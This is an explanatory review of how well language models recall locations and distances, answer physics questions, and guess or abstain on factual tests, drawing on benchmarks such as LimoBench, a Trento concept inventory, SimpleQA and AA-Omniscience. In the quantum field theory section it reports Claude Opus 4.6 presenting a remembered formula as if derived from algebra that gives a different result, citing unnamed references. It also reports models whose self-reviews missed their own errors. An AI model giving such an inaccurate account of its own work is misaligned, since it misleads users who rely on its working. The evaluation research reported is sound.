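Over short distances, even a small error in a recalled position matters. In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 times each for the coordinates of St Anne's Column, a monument in the centre of Innsbruck, to six decimal places, a precision of about ten centimetres. The typical error was 268 metres for GPT-4o and 317 metres for Gemini.

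Gemini's answers mostly fell within a few dozen metres of one another, but they centred on a point more than 300 metres too far north. A user who asked again to check would have seen nearly the same position each time and might have taken that as confirmation. The researchers suspect that better-known sights north of the column, such as the Golden Roof, shifted the estimates towards them.

Choudhary, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LimoBench*, tested this kind of local knowledge in current models. They wrote 82 questions about West Lafayette, Indiana, the home of Purdue University, with all the places inside an area of 5.8 by 4.9 km. Seventy of the questions are plainly worded, with ten for each of seven tasks:

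- give the coordinates of a named place (geocoding)
- name the place at given coordinates
- give the compass direction from one place to another
- give the length of a route by car, by bicycle or on foot
- list the places of some kind within an area
- list the nearest places of some kind
- pair up places that are close to each other, such as a pub and a car repair shop

The other 12 use nicknames and descriptions, such as "the barbershop next to Fresh Thyme". The researchers took the correct answers from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, and ran each set of questions three times on each model.

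The main comparison covers the 70 plain questions. For these four models, the paper gives scores both from memory and with map tools:

| Model | From memory | With map tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 11.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0% | 73.6% |

The best score from memory was 12.0%, by Claude Opus 5.5. Most of these tests used low reasoning effort, but more effort made little difference to GPT-6 Luna, a small, cheap model. At the high setting it scored 4.3%, and its average response took 28 seconds instead of six. Reasoning helped models recall stored facts in the Wikipedia test, but it cannot supply a church's position if the model never learned it.

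To count as correct, coordinates had to be within 50 metres of the right point, and a route length had to be within 1% or one metre of the true length. The routes were 0.8 to 6.4 km long, so the permitted error was 8 to 64 metres. An answer that was 3% off would be accurate enough for a cyclist, but it scored zero, the same as one that was twice the true length. The low scores show that the models lack exact knowledge of the city, but the models may still be able to give useful rough estimates.

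Even so, GPT-6 Luna's score from memory is hardly evidence of local knowledge. It got 20% of the direction questions right, and those answers account for almost all of its 3.1% overall score. Someone choosing among the eight compass points at random would get 12.5% on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 40%, but there were only ten direction questions.

In a smaller trial, Choudhary and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash to convert ten places to coordinates, and ten coordinates to places, in each of four cities. The errors ranged from hundreds of metres to several kilometres and were generally larger in West Lafayette and Indianapolis than in Chicago and New York. Each task had only ten questions per city and was run once, so this is weak evidence that the models would do better in a famous city, though it is consistent with the regional gaps in GPSBench.

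Limo, the researchers' own software, gave GPT-6 Luna 12 tools for looking up places, measuring routes, finding directions and searching the map, so the model no longer had to know anything about West Lafayette. It only had to choose the right tools and pass them the right names, and a database and a routing engine then found the answers. With the tools, the model correctly answered every question about coordinates, place names, directions and routes. The average response took 0.2 seconds longer than without tools and cost 2.2 times as much.

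Accuracy depended on having the right tools for the question. With a rival set of tools that included none for routes, GPT-6 Luna got every route question wrong and scored 75.8% overall. With another set that lacked several necessary tools, it scored 50.8%. On the 12 questions with nicknames and descriptions, it scored 95.8% with Limo at low reasoning effort and 100% at high effort. Two of its mistakes came from picking the wrong Starbucks.

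The 99.3% score measures agreement with the map, because Limo uses the same map data, address search and routing engine that produced the correct answers. If OpenStreetMap has a shop on the wrong corner, a model that repeats the mistake is still marked correct. The result shows that GPT-6 Luna can use good map tools almost without error, but the accuracy of its answers still depends on the map. The test also covered only one small city, with ten questions per task, though this hardly affects the comparison with memory because a gap of 96 percentage points is far too large to be an accident of the sample.

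### Distances between named places

Users are most likely to ask for the distance between two named places, but researchers have rarely tested this question. Truong and colleagues open their paper with "How far is it from Tokyo to Sydney?", but their distance task supplies the coordinates.

*Exploring challenges of Large Language Models in estimating the distance*, which Karimi and Janowicz presented at a conference in September 2024, compares ChatGPT's answers with Google Maps road distances for a handful of examples. ChatGPT gave 295 km for Vienna to Salzburg (295.4 km on Google Maps) and 445 km for Tehran to Isfahan (440 km). For the small Iranian towns of Kashmar and Kesheh, which are 895 km apart by road, it answered 110 km in English and 57 km in Persian. Naming the provinces in the English question raised the answer to 465 km, little more than half the true distance.

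ChatGPT was close for at least one pair of small towns, Zwettl and Bad Goisern in Austria. It gave 220 km, 4% more than the map's 211 km, although Karimi and Janowicz present the pair as an example of failure. They also warn about places that share a name. ChatGPT gave reasonable distances from New York to the Springfields in Massachusetts and Virginia, but a user who leaves out the state may get the distance to the wrong one.

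Larger tests of the individual steps are also mostly old. In *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023) asked early open models for the coordinates of 3,527 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The average error ranged from 386 km, for a version of LLaMA that gave coordinates for only 31% of the cities, to 7,714 km. When the researchers put three worked examples before the question, the same LLaMA model gave coordinates for 99% of the cities, and its average error rose to 1,634 km. The examples seem to have made it guess in cases where it would otherwise not have given coordinates.

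Travel times are even harder to estimate because they depend on more than coordinates. Campanella and van der Goot (2024), in *Big City Bias*, asked five models for driving times between random points in 384 metropolitan areas of the United States. GPT-4 did best, but half of its errors were larger than 52%. Its average error was 57% in the ten largest areas and 233% in the ten smallest. But across all 384 areas, population explained less than 4% of the variation in its errors, so its estimates for big cities were not reliable either.

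No study from 2026 appears to have tested current models on kilometres between named cities. The closest, *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026), tested whether models could classify pairs of named wards (small local districts) as close together or far apart. Pairs counted as far if the distance between them was above the median, which was 1,637 km in the United States. Two small Qwen models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, did no better than chance, while larger ones could tell near from far to some extent. In Britain, most models also used a cut-off much shorter than the median, so they called many pairs "far" that the test counted as close. A model may therefore use "close" differently from the user even when it places the locations correctly.

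What current models can do from memory therefore has to be partly inferred. If a model misplaces two towns by 11 km each, the distance between them can be wrong by as much as 22 km, so it is sure to be within 5% only when the towns are at least 440 km apart. In GPSBench's longitude test, most answers about lesser-known towns missed by more than a tenth of a degree, and errors that large often make this minimum distance longer. If a model misplaces two landmarks by 300 metres each, as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash roughly did in Innsbruck, the minimum distance is 12 km.

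A current model should therefore be able to give the straight-line distance between two large, well-known cities several hundred kilometres apart to within a few percent. It has probably also memorised the road distance for pairs that people often write about, such as Vienna and Salzburg. Without tools, its answers are unreliable for neighbouring small towns, addresses within one city, and road journeys between little-known places. If several towns share a name, even a long-distance answer can be wrong unless the user adds the state or country.

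## Tests of physics answers and explanations

Leading chatbots now correctly answer most textbook physics questions that are posed in words and include all the important information. In early 2023, ChatGPT got many basic ones wrong. Most of the remaining errors involve pictures, altered versions of familiar problems, and questions that depend on an unstated assumption. Chatbots also tend to explain their physics answers, and the explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right.

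### Concept inventories

Much of the evidence comes from concept inventories, which are standardised multiple-choice tests of the basic ideas in a subject. They need little calculation, and many of the wrong options match mistakes that students commonly make. The best known, the Force Concept Inventory, has 30 questions about forces and motion. A thrown ball needs no force to keep moving, and after it leaves the hand only gravity and air resistance act on it. Some of the test's wrong options appeal to students who think the throw gives the ball a force, or "impetus", that gradually runs out.

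In 2023 Gerd Kortemeyer of ETH Zurich gave this test to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. According to *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT* (2023), it got 18 questions right, and several of its errors fitted the impetus idea. Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt, in *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions*, found a similar pattern in physics and chemistry. ChatGPT usually had the theory right but often misapplied it to the situation in the question, as students do.

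*How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT gave very different wrong explanations when the same question was repeated. The physics students in the study could judge its answers only as far as their own knowledge went, so those who most needed an explanation were the least able to spot a bad one.

Scores soon rose, with GPT-4 getting 22 of 23 questions right in a follow-up on the same inventory. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 54 inventories, from mechanics to astronomy. They submitted each question three times as a screenshot, including any pictures. GPT-4o averaged 71.1% on the English versions, ranging from 35% in laboratory skills to 85% in thermodynamics.

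Across all languages, GPT-4o correctly answered 81% of text-only questions, 79% of questions with a picture it didn't need, and only 49% of questions with a picture it did need. In more than half of the questions it got wrong all three times, it chose the same wrong option each time. If it had chosen among the four wrong options at random, that would have happened in about 6% of cases.

Many of these inventories have circulated for years, so a model may have seen the questions in training.

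### An inventory the models had not seen

Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, avoided this problem by using an unpublished inventory. Its 21 questions concern relative motion, such as how a falling object looks from a moving train, and 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento had taken it. Around the turn of 2026, the researchers submitted a screenshot of each question 30 times to each of three models:

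| | Average score | Questions with 100% correct answers | Questions with under 50% correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 73.3% | 10 | 5 |
| Students | 61.5% | 0 | 7 |

The Gemini models ran with reasoning on, which makes the comparison unfair to GPT-5.2. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 scored 85–86%.

Each model had to describe the picture, work through the physics and then choose an option, so the researchers could see where an answer went wrong. Most errors began in the description of the picture, including all of Gemini 3 Flash's. About two-thirds of Gemini 3 Flash's errors came from one question, about the surface of a liquid in a container sliding down a rough slope.

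The clearest case is a question about a drone. Roberto sits on a bridge while Alice passes by on a boat, and a drone flies straight across the river. Is the drone faster or slower from Alice's point of view than from Roberto's? If the drone's speed is u, the boat's speed is v and the angle between their directions is α, then the speed that Alice observes, u′, is given by

u′² = u² + v² − 2uv cos α

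In the picture the drone flies at right angles to the boat, so the last term is zero and Alice always sees the higher speed. In all 30 runs, GPT-5.2 answered that nobody could tell without knowing the two speeds. It had described the drone as flying partly in the boat's direction. Its answer would have been correct for that picture, where u′ is larger than u only if v is more than 2u cos α. About 85% of the students got the question right. GPT-5.2 still almost never did with reasoning on, because extra reasoning doesn't help if it starts from the wrong picture.

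Reasoning did help when the model got the physics wrong. One question was how a pendulum with a rigid rod moves if the whole apparatus is in free fall. The bob keeps moving in a circle at constant speed, because the rod still pulls it inwards. GPT-5.2 got this right in 18 of 30 runs without reasoning and in every run with it. In the 12 wrong runs, it concluded that the bob would move in a straight line, then chose "parabolic motion" as the closest option.

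A single word could affect accuracy as much as a picture. The English version of the first question originally used "comoving" for an Italian phrase meaning "attached to the body". "Comoving" has a specialised meaning in relativity. With that wording, GPT-5.2 chose a wrong option in 97% of runs, although 87% of the students had answered correctly. When the researchers changed the word to "attached", its failure rate fell to 20%. The table uses the corrected wording. Both Gemini models answered correctly in every run with either word.

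When a model got a question wrong, it usually repeated the same wrong option, whereas the students' errors were more spread out. This comparison is a little misleading, because 30 runs of one model are more like 30 answers from one student than answers from 30 students. But the models' most common wrong answer was also often different from the students'. The resemblance to students' misconceptions that researchers had noticed in 2023 had largely disappeared.

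### How much pictures still matter

Bralin and Rebello (2026), in *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, measured the effect of pictures on a larger set of questions. They took 1,203 problems from a standard university textbook, Halliday and Resnick's *Fundamentals of Physics*, and gave each one five times to o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. It got 96% of the text-only problems right and 79% of those with images. GPT-5 marked the answers. The researchers checked 600 of its marks and disagreed with 14, far too few to explain the gap.

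Some topics were much harder than others. In the first chapter on waves, o4-mini got 93% of the text problems right but only 17% of the picture problems, though there were just seven of these. It scored 94% on the problems the textbook marks as easy, 88% on the medium ones and 84% on the hard ones.

Newer models do better on physics questions. For *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), researchers at University College London wrote 15 problems that nobody could solve without the diagram, including circuits, forces on slopes and particle diagrams. In late 2025, ChatGPT-5.1 scored 94% to 96% in each of three subjects. Gemini 3 Pro scored 96% in quantum mechanics and 100% in the other two.

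The type of picture probably matters, since these results are otherwise hard to reconcile with GPT-5.2's failure on the drone question. Many of the pictures in the Trento inventory are hand-drawn scenes in perspective, where the reader has to work out directions in three dimensions, whereas a circuit diagram is flat and uses standard symbols. *Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro* (2026) reports that the same model still often solves a problem more reliably from text than from an equivalent figure. It describes a competition-winning system that first converts the figure into a structured description. Users can do something similar by stating in words which way each object moves or each force points.

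### Harder problems in text

Models now do well on much harder physics problems when the problems have no pictures. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-preview, both now well out of date, outscored the average participant in the German Physics Olympiad.

In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems they wrote in quantum field theory, the mathematical language of particle physics. The problems were at the level of advanced graduate courses and early research. Twelve models scored above 95%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100%, compared with 57% for GPT-4o. The weaker models mostly failed by applying the wrong physics. Such errors were uncommon among the stronger models,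 which instead made calculation mistakes, gave a familiar formula in place of the one the question asked for, or ignored instructions. Sonnet 5, for example, lost a mark because it didn't put a box around a correct answer.

The twelve best models made only 20 errors in 900 answers, too few to tell much about which kinds of error they make most often.

On some other physics tests, most apparent errors seem to come from the test or its marking rather than the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on CritPt, a set of research-level problems, was 32%. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent errors on CritPt and five other tests. They blamed the question or the official answer in 194 cases, the marking in 95 and the model in only 19. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the official answer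 was √6P/18. These are equal, about 0.136P, but the marking program gave no credit.

After the physicists repaired or removed the flawed questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5% on CritPt and between 79% and 95% on the other five tests. The scores before and after these changes don't cover the same set of questions, so we can't attribute the whole rise to better marking. But on CritPt, the model already scored 83% under the new marking procedure before anyone changed a question. Low scores on physics tests are therefore poor evidence that a model is bad at physics unless someone has checked the answer key.

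### Questions with a missing assumption

Many of the flawed questions left out information that the answer depended on. One asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two standard conventions to use for the spins, and the choice changes the energy by a factor of four. A model that uses one convention will look wrong to a reader who had the other in mind.

Ansari and colleagues reasonably blamed such questions rather than the model, but people outside physics often ask them. Someone who wants to know how long a ball takes to fall 20 metres probably won't mention air resistance. The usual formula gives two seconds, which is about right for a cricket ball but too short for a table-tennis ball. A good answer would state the assumption or ask what kind of ball it is.

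According to Bralin and Rebello, earlier research found that models often failed to supply sensible assumptions when a real-world problem lacked some of the numbers. None of the newer tests here measures how often current models state their assumptions. Gemini 3 Pro made a bad assumption on the drone question. In four of its 30 runs, it misread the picture and also assumed that boats in physics problems are generally slower than drones, which the question doesn't say. It concluded that Alice would see the drone move more slowly, the opposite of the right answer.

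### The familiar answer to a different question

Stock-answer errors like those on the car wash question also occur in advanced physics. Liu and colleagues found them in quantum field theory and call them "strong-prior" errors. One problem required finding a particular charge on a specified scale. Kimi K3 derived the right expression, but then made it more conventional by multiplying it by e, the strength of the electric interaction, so that the first term became the usual electric charge.

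Donaldson and colleagues describe a simpler case from special relativity. Two formulas convert positions between a stationary observer and one moving at speed v:

x′ = γ(x − vt) and x = γ(x′ + vt′)

The standard Lorentz formula for position, x′ = γ(x − vt), starts from the stationary observer's measurements, while its inverse, x = γ(x′ + vt′), starts from the moving observer's. One question required the inverse, but models from 2024 consistently used the standard formula, probably because it is much more common in physics texts. The difference can be large. If v is 60% of the speed of light, γ is 1.25. When the moving observer records an event 4 light-seconds away at a time of 5 seconds, the inverse formula puts it 1.25 × (4 + 3) = 8.75 light-seconds from the stationary observer. The standard formula, given the same numbers, gives 1.25 × (4 − 3) = 1.25 light-seconds.

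Pictures can trigger the same error. In one of the London problems, a horizontal force acts on an object on a slope. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash misread the direction of the force, they treated it as parallel to the slope, as in most textbook exercises. On a frictionless 30° slope, holding a block still takes half its weight if the push is parallel to the slope, but 58% if the push is horizontal. ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly read the direction correctly.

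Stronger models make similar errors on harder problems. Ansari and colleagues give the example of a projectile that explodes in flight. In the familiar version, a shell that would have landed 100 metres away bursts at the top of its path into two equal halves, one of which drops straight down and lands at 50 metres. The other must land at 150 metres, because the centre of mass continues along the original path and the two landing points have to average 100. This argument works only if the halves land at the same moment. GPT-5.6 Sol received a version in which the pieces could land at different times, but still used the centre-of-mass argument in all four attempts.

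Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on imaginary worlds with different laws of physics. The models read everyday descriptions of a world, worked out its rules and used them to predict new situations. In one world, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration, so a cart pushed with a constant force for twice as long goes twice as far. In the real world, a cart starting from rest would go four times as far.

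The models passed every required stage in six of 15 trials in that world, six of 15 in a world based on Aristotle's physics and none of 15 in the most complicated one, called Decay World. In Decay World they almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often got the amount wrong because they reverted to the formulas of real physics. The pass mark was strict, since one failed stage meant failing the whole trial, and few users will ask about Decay World. But the result fits the other cases. A model is most likely to give a wrong stock answer when a question looks like a standard problem but differs in one detail.

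### A falsehood from the textbooks

A stock-answer error is an answer that would be correct for a different question. A model can also repeat a false claim that is common in the text it learned from, which researchers call an imitative falsehood. For example, a model could pick up the "equal transit time" explanation of how wings produce lift in this way.

The equal-transit-time explanation of lift starts from the fact that many wings are more curved on top than underneath, so the path over the top is longer. It assumes that two neighbouring parcels of air that separate at the front of the wing must meet again at the back, so the upper parcel has to move faster. Faster air has lower pressure, by Bernoulli's principle, and the higher pressure below pushes the wing up.

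The air above a lifting wing does move faster, and its pressure is lower. The false step is the claim that the two parcels must meet. Nothing makes them do so, and experiments with pulses of smoke show that the upper air moves much faster than this explanation requires. A rough calculation shows how much lift is missing. Take a light aircraft with 16 m² of wing, flying at 60 metres per second, whose upper surface is 2% longer than the lower one. Equal transit would make the upper air 2% faster, or 61.2 metres per second. With an air density of 1.225 kg/m³, the pressure difference is

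½ × 1.225 × (61.2² − 60²) ≈ 89 pascals

Over the whole wing, that gives about 1,430 newtons of lift, enough to hold up 145 kg, but an aircraft of this size weighs about a tonne. A flat plate tilted into the wind also produces lift, even though its two sides are equally long.

*On the Origins and Relevance of the Equal Transit Time Fallacy* (Wild, 2021) traces the idea that air parcels parted by a wing reach its trailing edge together to the mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert, who assumed it in 1744 and derived it in 1752 for an idealised fluid without friction. Leonhard Euler confirmed the result in 1757. The two parcels do arrive together in such a fluid, but the same theory predicts that the wing has no lift. The explanation nevertheless lasted until recently in schools, pilot training and even some university physics courses.

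More training on text that contains this explanation does not by itself remove it. The training text will also include many corrections, since popular science channels have disputed the idea for years. Which version a user gets depends on the balance between the explanation and its corrections, on post-training, and perhaps on the wording of the question. No published test appears to have measured how often current chatbots still give the false explanation.

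TruthfulQA, the best-known general test of imitative falsehoods, has 817 questions chosen to draw out common misconceptions. *CHORD* (2026) points out that a fluent and common answer to one of them may be the false answer the test is meant to expose. *DISCO* (2025) gives the example of a question about which company makes the objectively best razor. Models often answer "Gillette", probably because of advertising slogans in their training data, but the truthful answer is that no razor is objectively the best.

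TruthfulQA is no longer very useful for judging the newest models. Recent papers mostly use it to test methods for detecting or preventing false answers, and scores for the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find. Its questions and answers have also been public for years, so a high score might only show that a model has memorized them.

Another problem is that the wording of an answer can hint at whether it is true. According to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), the true answers tend to be longer and more cautious than the false ones. A simple classifier that used this difference ranked a true answer above a false one about 73% of the time. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes an attempt to remove such clues by having a language model rewrite the answers in matching styles. Rewriting can change whether an answer is true, so the instructions include a warning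 that adding "not" to the myth that ostriches bury their heads in the sand makes it true.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Most of these tests grade only the final answer, but someone who wants to understand how a wing works also needs a correct explanation. A concept inventory records which option the model chose, and Bralin and Rebello compared o4-mini's results with the answers at the back of the textbook.

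Donaldson and colleagues marked the working, so a correct number reached through faulty steps scored zero. On 18 university problems, almost all solvable from the text, the three newest models still scored between 97% and 100% in every subject. These results are better evidence that current models can explain standard physics than high scores on answers alone. One of the few remaining weaknesses was the direction of an induced electric current, which the models sometimes got wrong after doing the rest of the calculation correctly.

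The explanations also revealed some lucky answers in the Trento test. One question was about the liquid in a container sliding down a frictionless slope. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right option in all 30 runs but described the picture incorrectly in 23 of them. The mistake happened to affect only one of the wrong options.

When the slope is rough, the surface of the liquid should tilt less steeply than the slope. GPT-5.2 chose the right option in only one of 30 runs. Its explanation in that run described the surface as steeper than the slope, which is physically impossible, and it picked the correct drawing only because it misread the drawing as well.

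Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check whether the working behind each correct answer in quantum field theory supported that answer. Across the 39 models, an average of 7.2% of correct answers failed. The rate was roughly 20–40% for Meta's Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. These figures depend on another model's judgement, but some of the failures are easy to verify. Claude Opus 4.6, asked for a quantity c that depends on a parameter λ, wrote a line of algebra that simplifies to c = 2 whatever λ is. It then mentioned "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and gave the correct formula, −12λ² + 12λ − 2. It had probably remembered the formula and presented it as the result of a calculation that does not produce it.

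Asking a model to check its own work does not reliably catch errors. In Zhang's tests with imaginary worlds, each model finished by reviewing its earlier steps. In at least two-thirds of the trials that contained an error, the model reported none.

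## How often models guess wrongly when working from memory

The distance and physics tests mostly measured how often models were right. They show less about whether a model guesses or abstains when it doesn't know the answer. Some tests of short factual questions, run without search or other tools, count wrong answers and abstentions separately.

### Accuracy, error share and hallucination rate

Suppose two models face the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right. Model B gets 50 right and 5 wrong, and declines to answer the other 45.

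| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers ÷ all questions) | 60% | 50% |
| Error share (wrong answers ÷ all questions) | 40% | 5% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong answers ÷ questions it didn't get right) | 100% | 10% |

Model A is more accurate, with ten more right answers than model B, but it gives a wrong answer every time it lacks the right one. Only 5 of model B's 55 answers are wrong, so it is safer for someone who will act on an answer without checking it. A reader who checks everything might still prefer model A.

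This definition of the hallucination rate comes from AA-Omniscience, the newest of the three tests below. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" to mean the error share, which would give model A 40% instead of 100%.

### SimpleQA

Human annotators wrote the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024 (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Each question, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, needed a single short answer that would not change over time. The annotator then looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to write a new question unless at least one was wrong. A second annotator answered the question independently, and the researchers kept it only if the two answers agreed.

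As a final check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions. Wei and colleagues estimate from the disagreements that about 3% of the test is faulty. Ambiguity was one of the most common faults, such as asking for the distance between two cities without saying whether by road or by air.

ChatGPT grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that includes a wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it hedges. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, so a response that names him but adds, with some doubt, that Virgil van Dijk also scored is incorrect. The researchers read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades.

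GPT-4o got 38% of the questions right and 61% wrong, and declined 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got fewer right, 29%, but also far fewer wrong, 36%, because it declined 35%. By AA-Omniscience's definition, their hallucination rates were 98% and 51%.

In September 2025 OpenAI used SimpleQA to compare two of its small reasoning models. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the other 52%. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. But GPT-5-thinking-mini was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered (26 of every 48).

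### SimpleQA Verified

Many of SimpleQA's questions were too alike. For example, 119 were about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), a team at Google, cut the test to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed near-duplicates, questions whose sources disagreed, and questions based on websites that restrict AI companies' use of their content. They also balanced the topics and the types of answer.

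The cleaning made the test easier, because some of the models' apparent errors had come from mistakes in the test. To compensate, the team favoured hard questions throughout. When choosing among similar questions, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong, and at the end they discarded 73 that leading models all answered correctly.

They also changed how the test treats numbers. The original instructions required a number to match the reference answer to its last significant figure. The new ones give a permitted range, typically about 1% either side for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones. One question asks how long the Cape Town Cycle Tour was in 1989. The reference answer is 105 km, but an answer of 103 km now counts as correct. The range can be much tighter for coordinates. The permitted longitudes for Lilongwe, Malawi's capital,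 cover a strip less than 5 km wide.

Vague numbers are graded leniently. If the true figure is 120,000, the response "around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the answer. By the same rule, a chatbot's statement that Sydney is "around 7,300 km" from Tokyo might count as not attempted, though most users would take it as an answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 13 models tested, with 55% right and 44% wrong. GPT-5 got 51% right and 44% wrong. Claude Opus 4 got only 19% right and 16% wrong because it declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions. When GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 did answer, each was right 54% of the time.

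### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, built a test that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system drew the questions from authoritative publications and rewrote or discarded unclear ones. For example, it rewrote "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The questions are meant to be ones that only an expert could answer, and the company tried them on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard enough.

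The instructions tell each model to answer only if it is confident, and explain that declining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades the response. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A response that admits to not being certain of the value counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate and net score are then

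hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

Model A in the earlier example would have a net score of 20 and model B a score of 45.

A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and its net score of zero would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. In Artificial Analysis' results from around September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

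The company revised the test in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

### The latest results

Two articles by Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), give hallucination rates for four leading models:

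| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

The first figure, GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% hallucination rate, is a share of the questions it didn't get right, not of all its answers. Multiplying it by the share of questions the model didn't get right gives the share of all questions it answered wrongly. If its accuracy were 70%, it would have missed 30 questions in every 100, answering about 18 of them wrongly and declining or being partially correct on the other 12. Of its 88 definite answers (70 right and 18 wrong), about one in five would be wrong.

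Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy of any model on Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 79% with maximum effort. Its net score is 67. That score is accuracy minus the percentage of questions answered wrongly, so the model must have got 12% wrong. Since it didn't answer 21% of the questions correctly, its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or about 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. However, only about 13% of its definite answers were wrong.

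Gemini 4 Argon guesses much less, but it also answers fewer questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2, at different effort settings, has the three highest net scores on the page, the lowest of which is 64. Gemini 4 Argon scored no higher than that and had a hallucination rate of 4%, so its accuracy was at most about 66%. It answered fewer than 5% of the questions wrongly and left roughly a third or more without a full answer.

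The effort setting can also affect the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort and, according to the results page, 4% at medium effort.

### Guessing across model generations

A new model can make fewer errors because it knows more or because it declines more often. Results for four of Anthropic's leading models, released over a little more than a year, help to separate the two. The accuracies and net scores come from Jackson and colleagues for Claude Opus 4.1, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page as it stood in March 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from the two later sets of results for the Fable models. The error shares and hallucination rates follow from them by the same calculation as before:

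| Model | Accuracy | Error share | Declined or partially correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | about 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 32% | 21% | about 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Accuracy rose with every model. Claude Opus 4.6 answered considerably more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.1 but gave about as many wrong answers, because it also declined less often. Claude Fable 5.1 gave fewer wrong answers than either, but its hallucination rate was the highest of the four because there were fewer questions it couldn't answer and it guessed on most of them. Claude Fable 5.2 took the revised test, but easier questions can't explain its improvement, since most models score lower on the new version than on the old.

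The trend was less regular for OpenAI's models. Accuracy on the original test rose from 20% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to about 40% for GPT-5, and Artificial Analysis later recorded 57% for GPT-5.5. But the tendency to guess did not decline as accuracy rose. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% at high effort, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol had one of 92% at maximum effort.

The rate then dropped sharply in a single release, to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Accuracy was also four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so the share of questions answered wrongly fell by at least 45%. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% is from the revised test, so it does not show that guessing has increased again.

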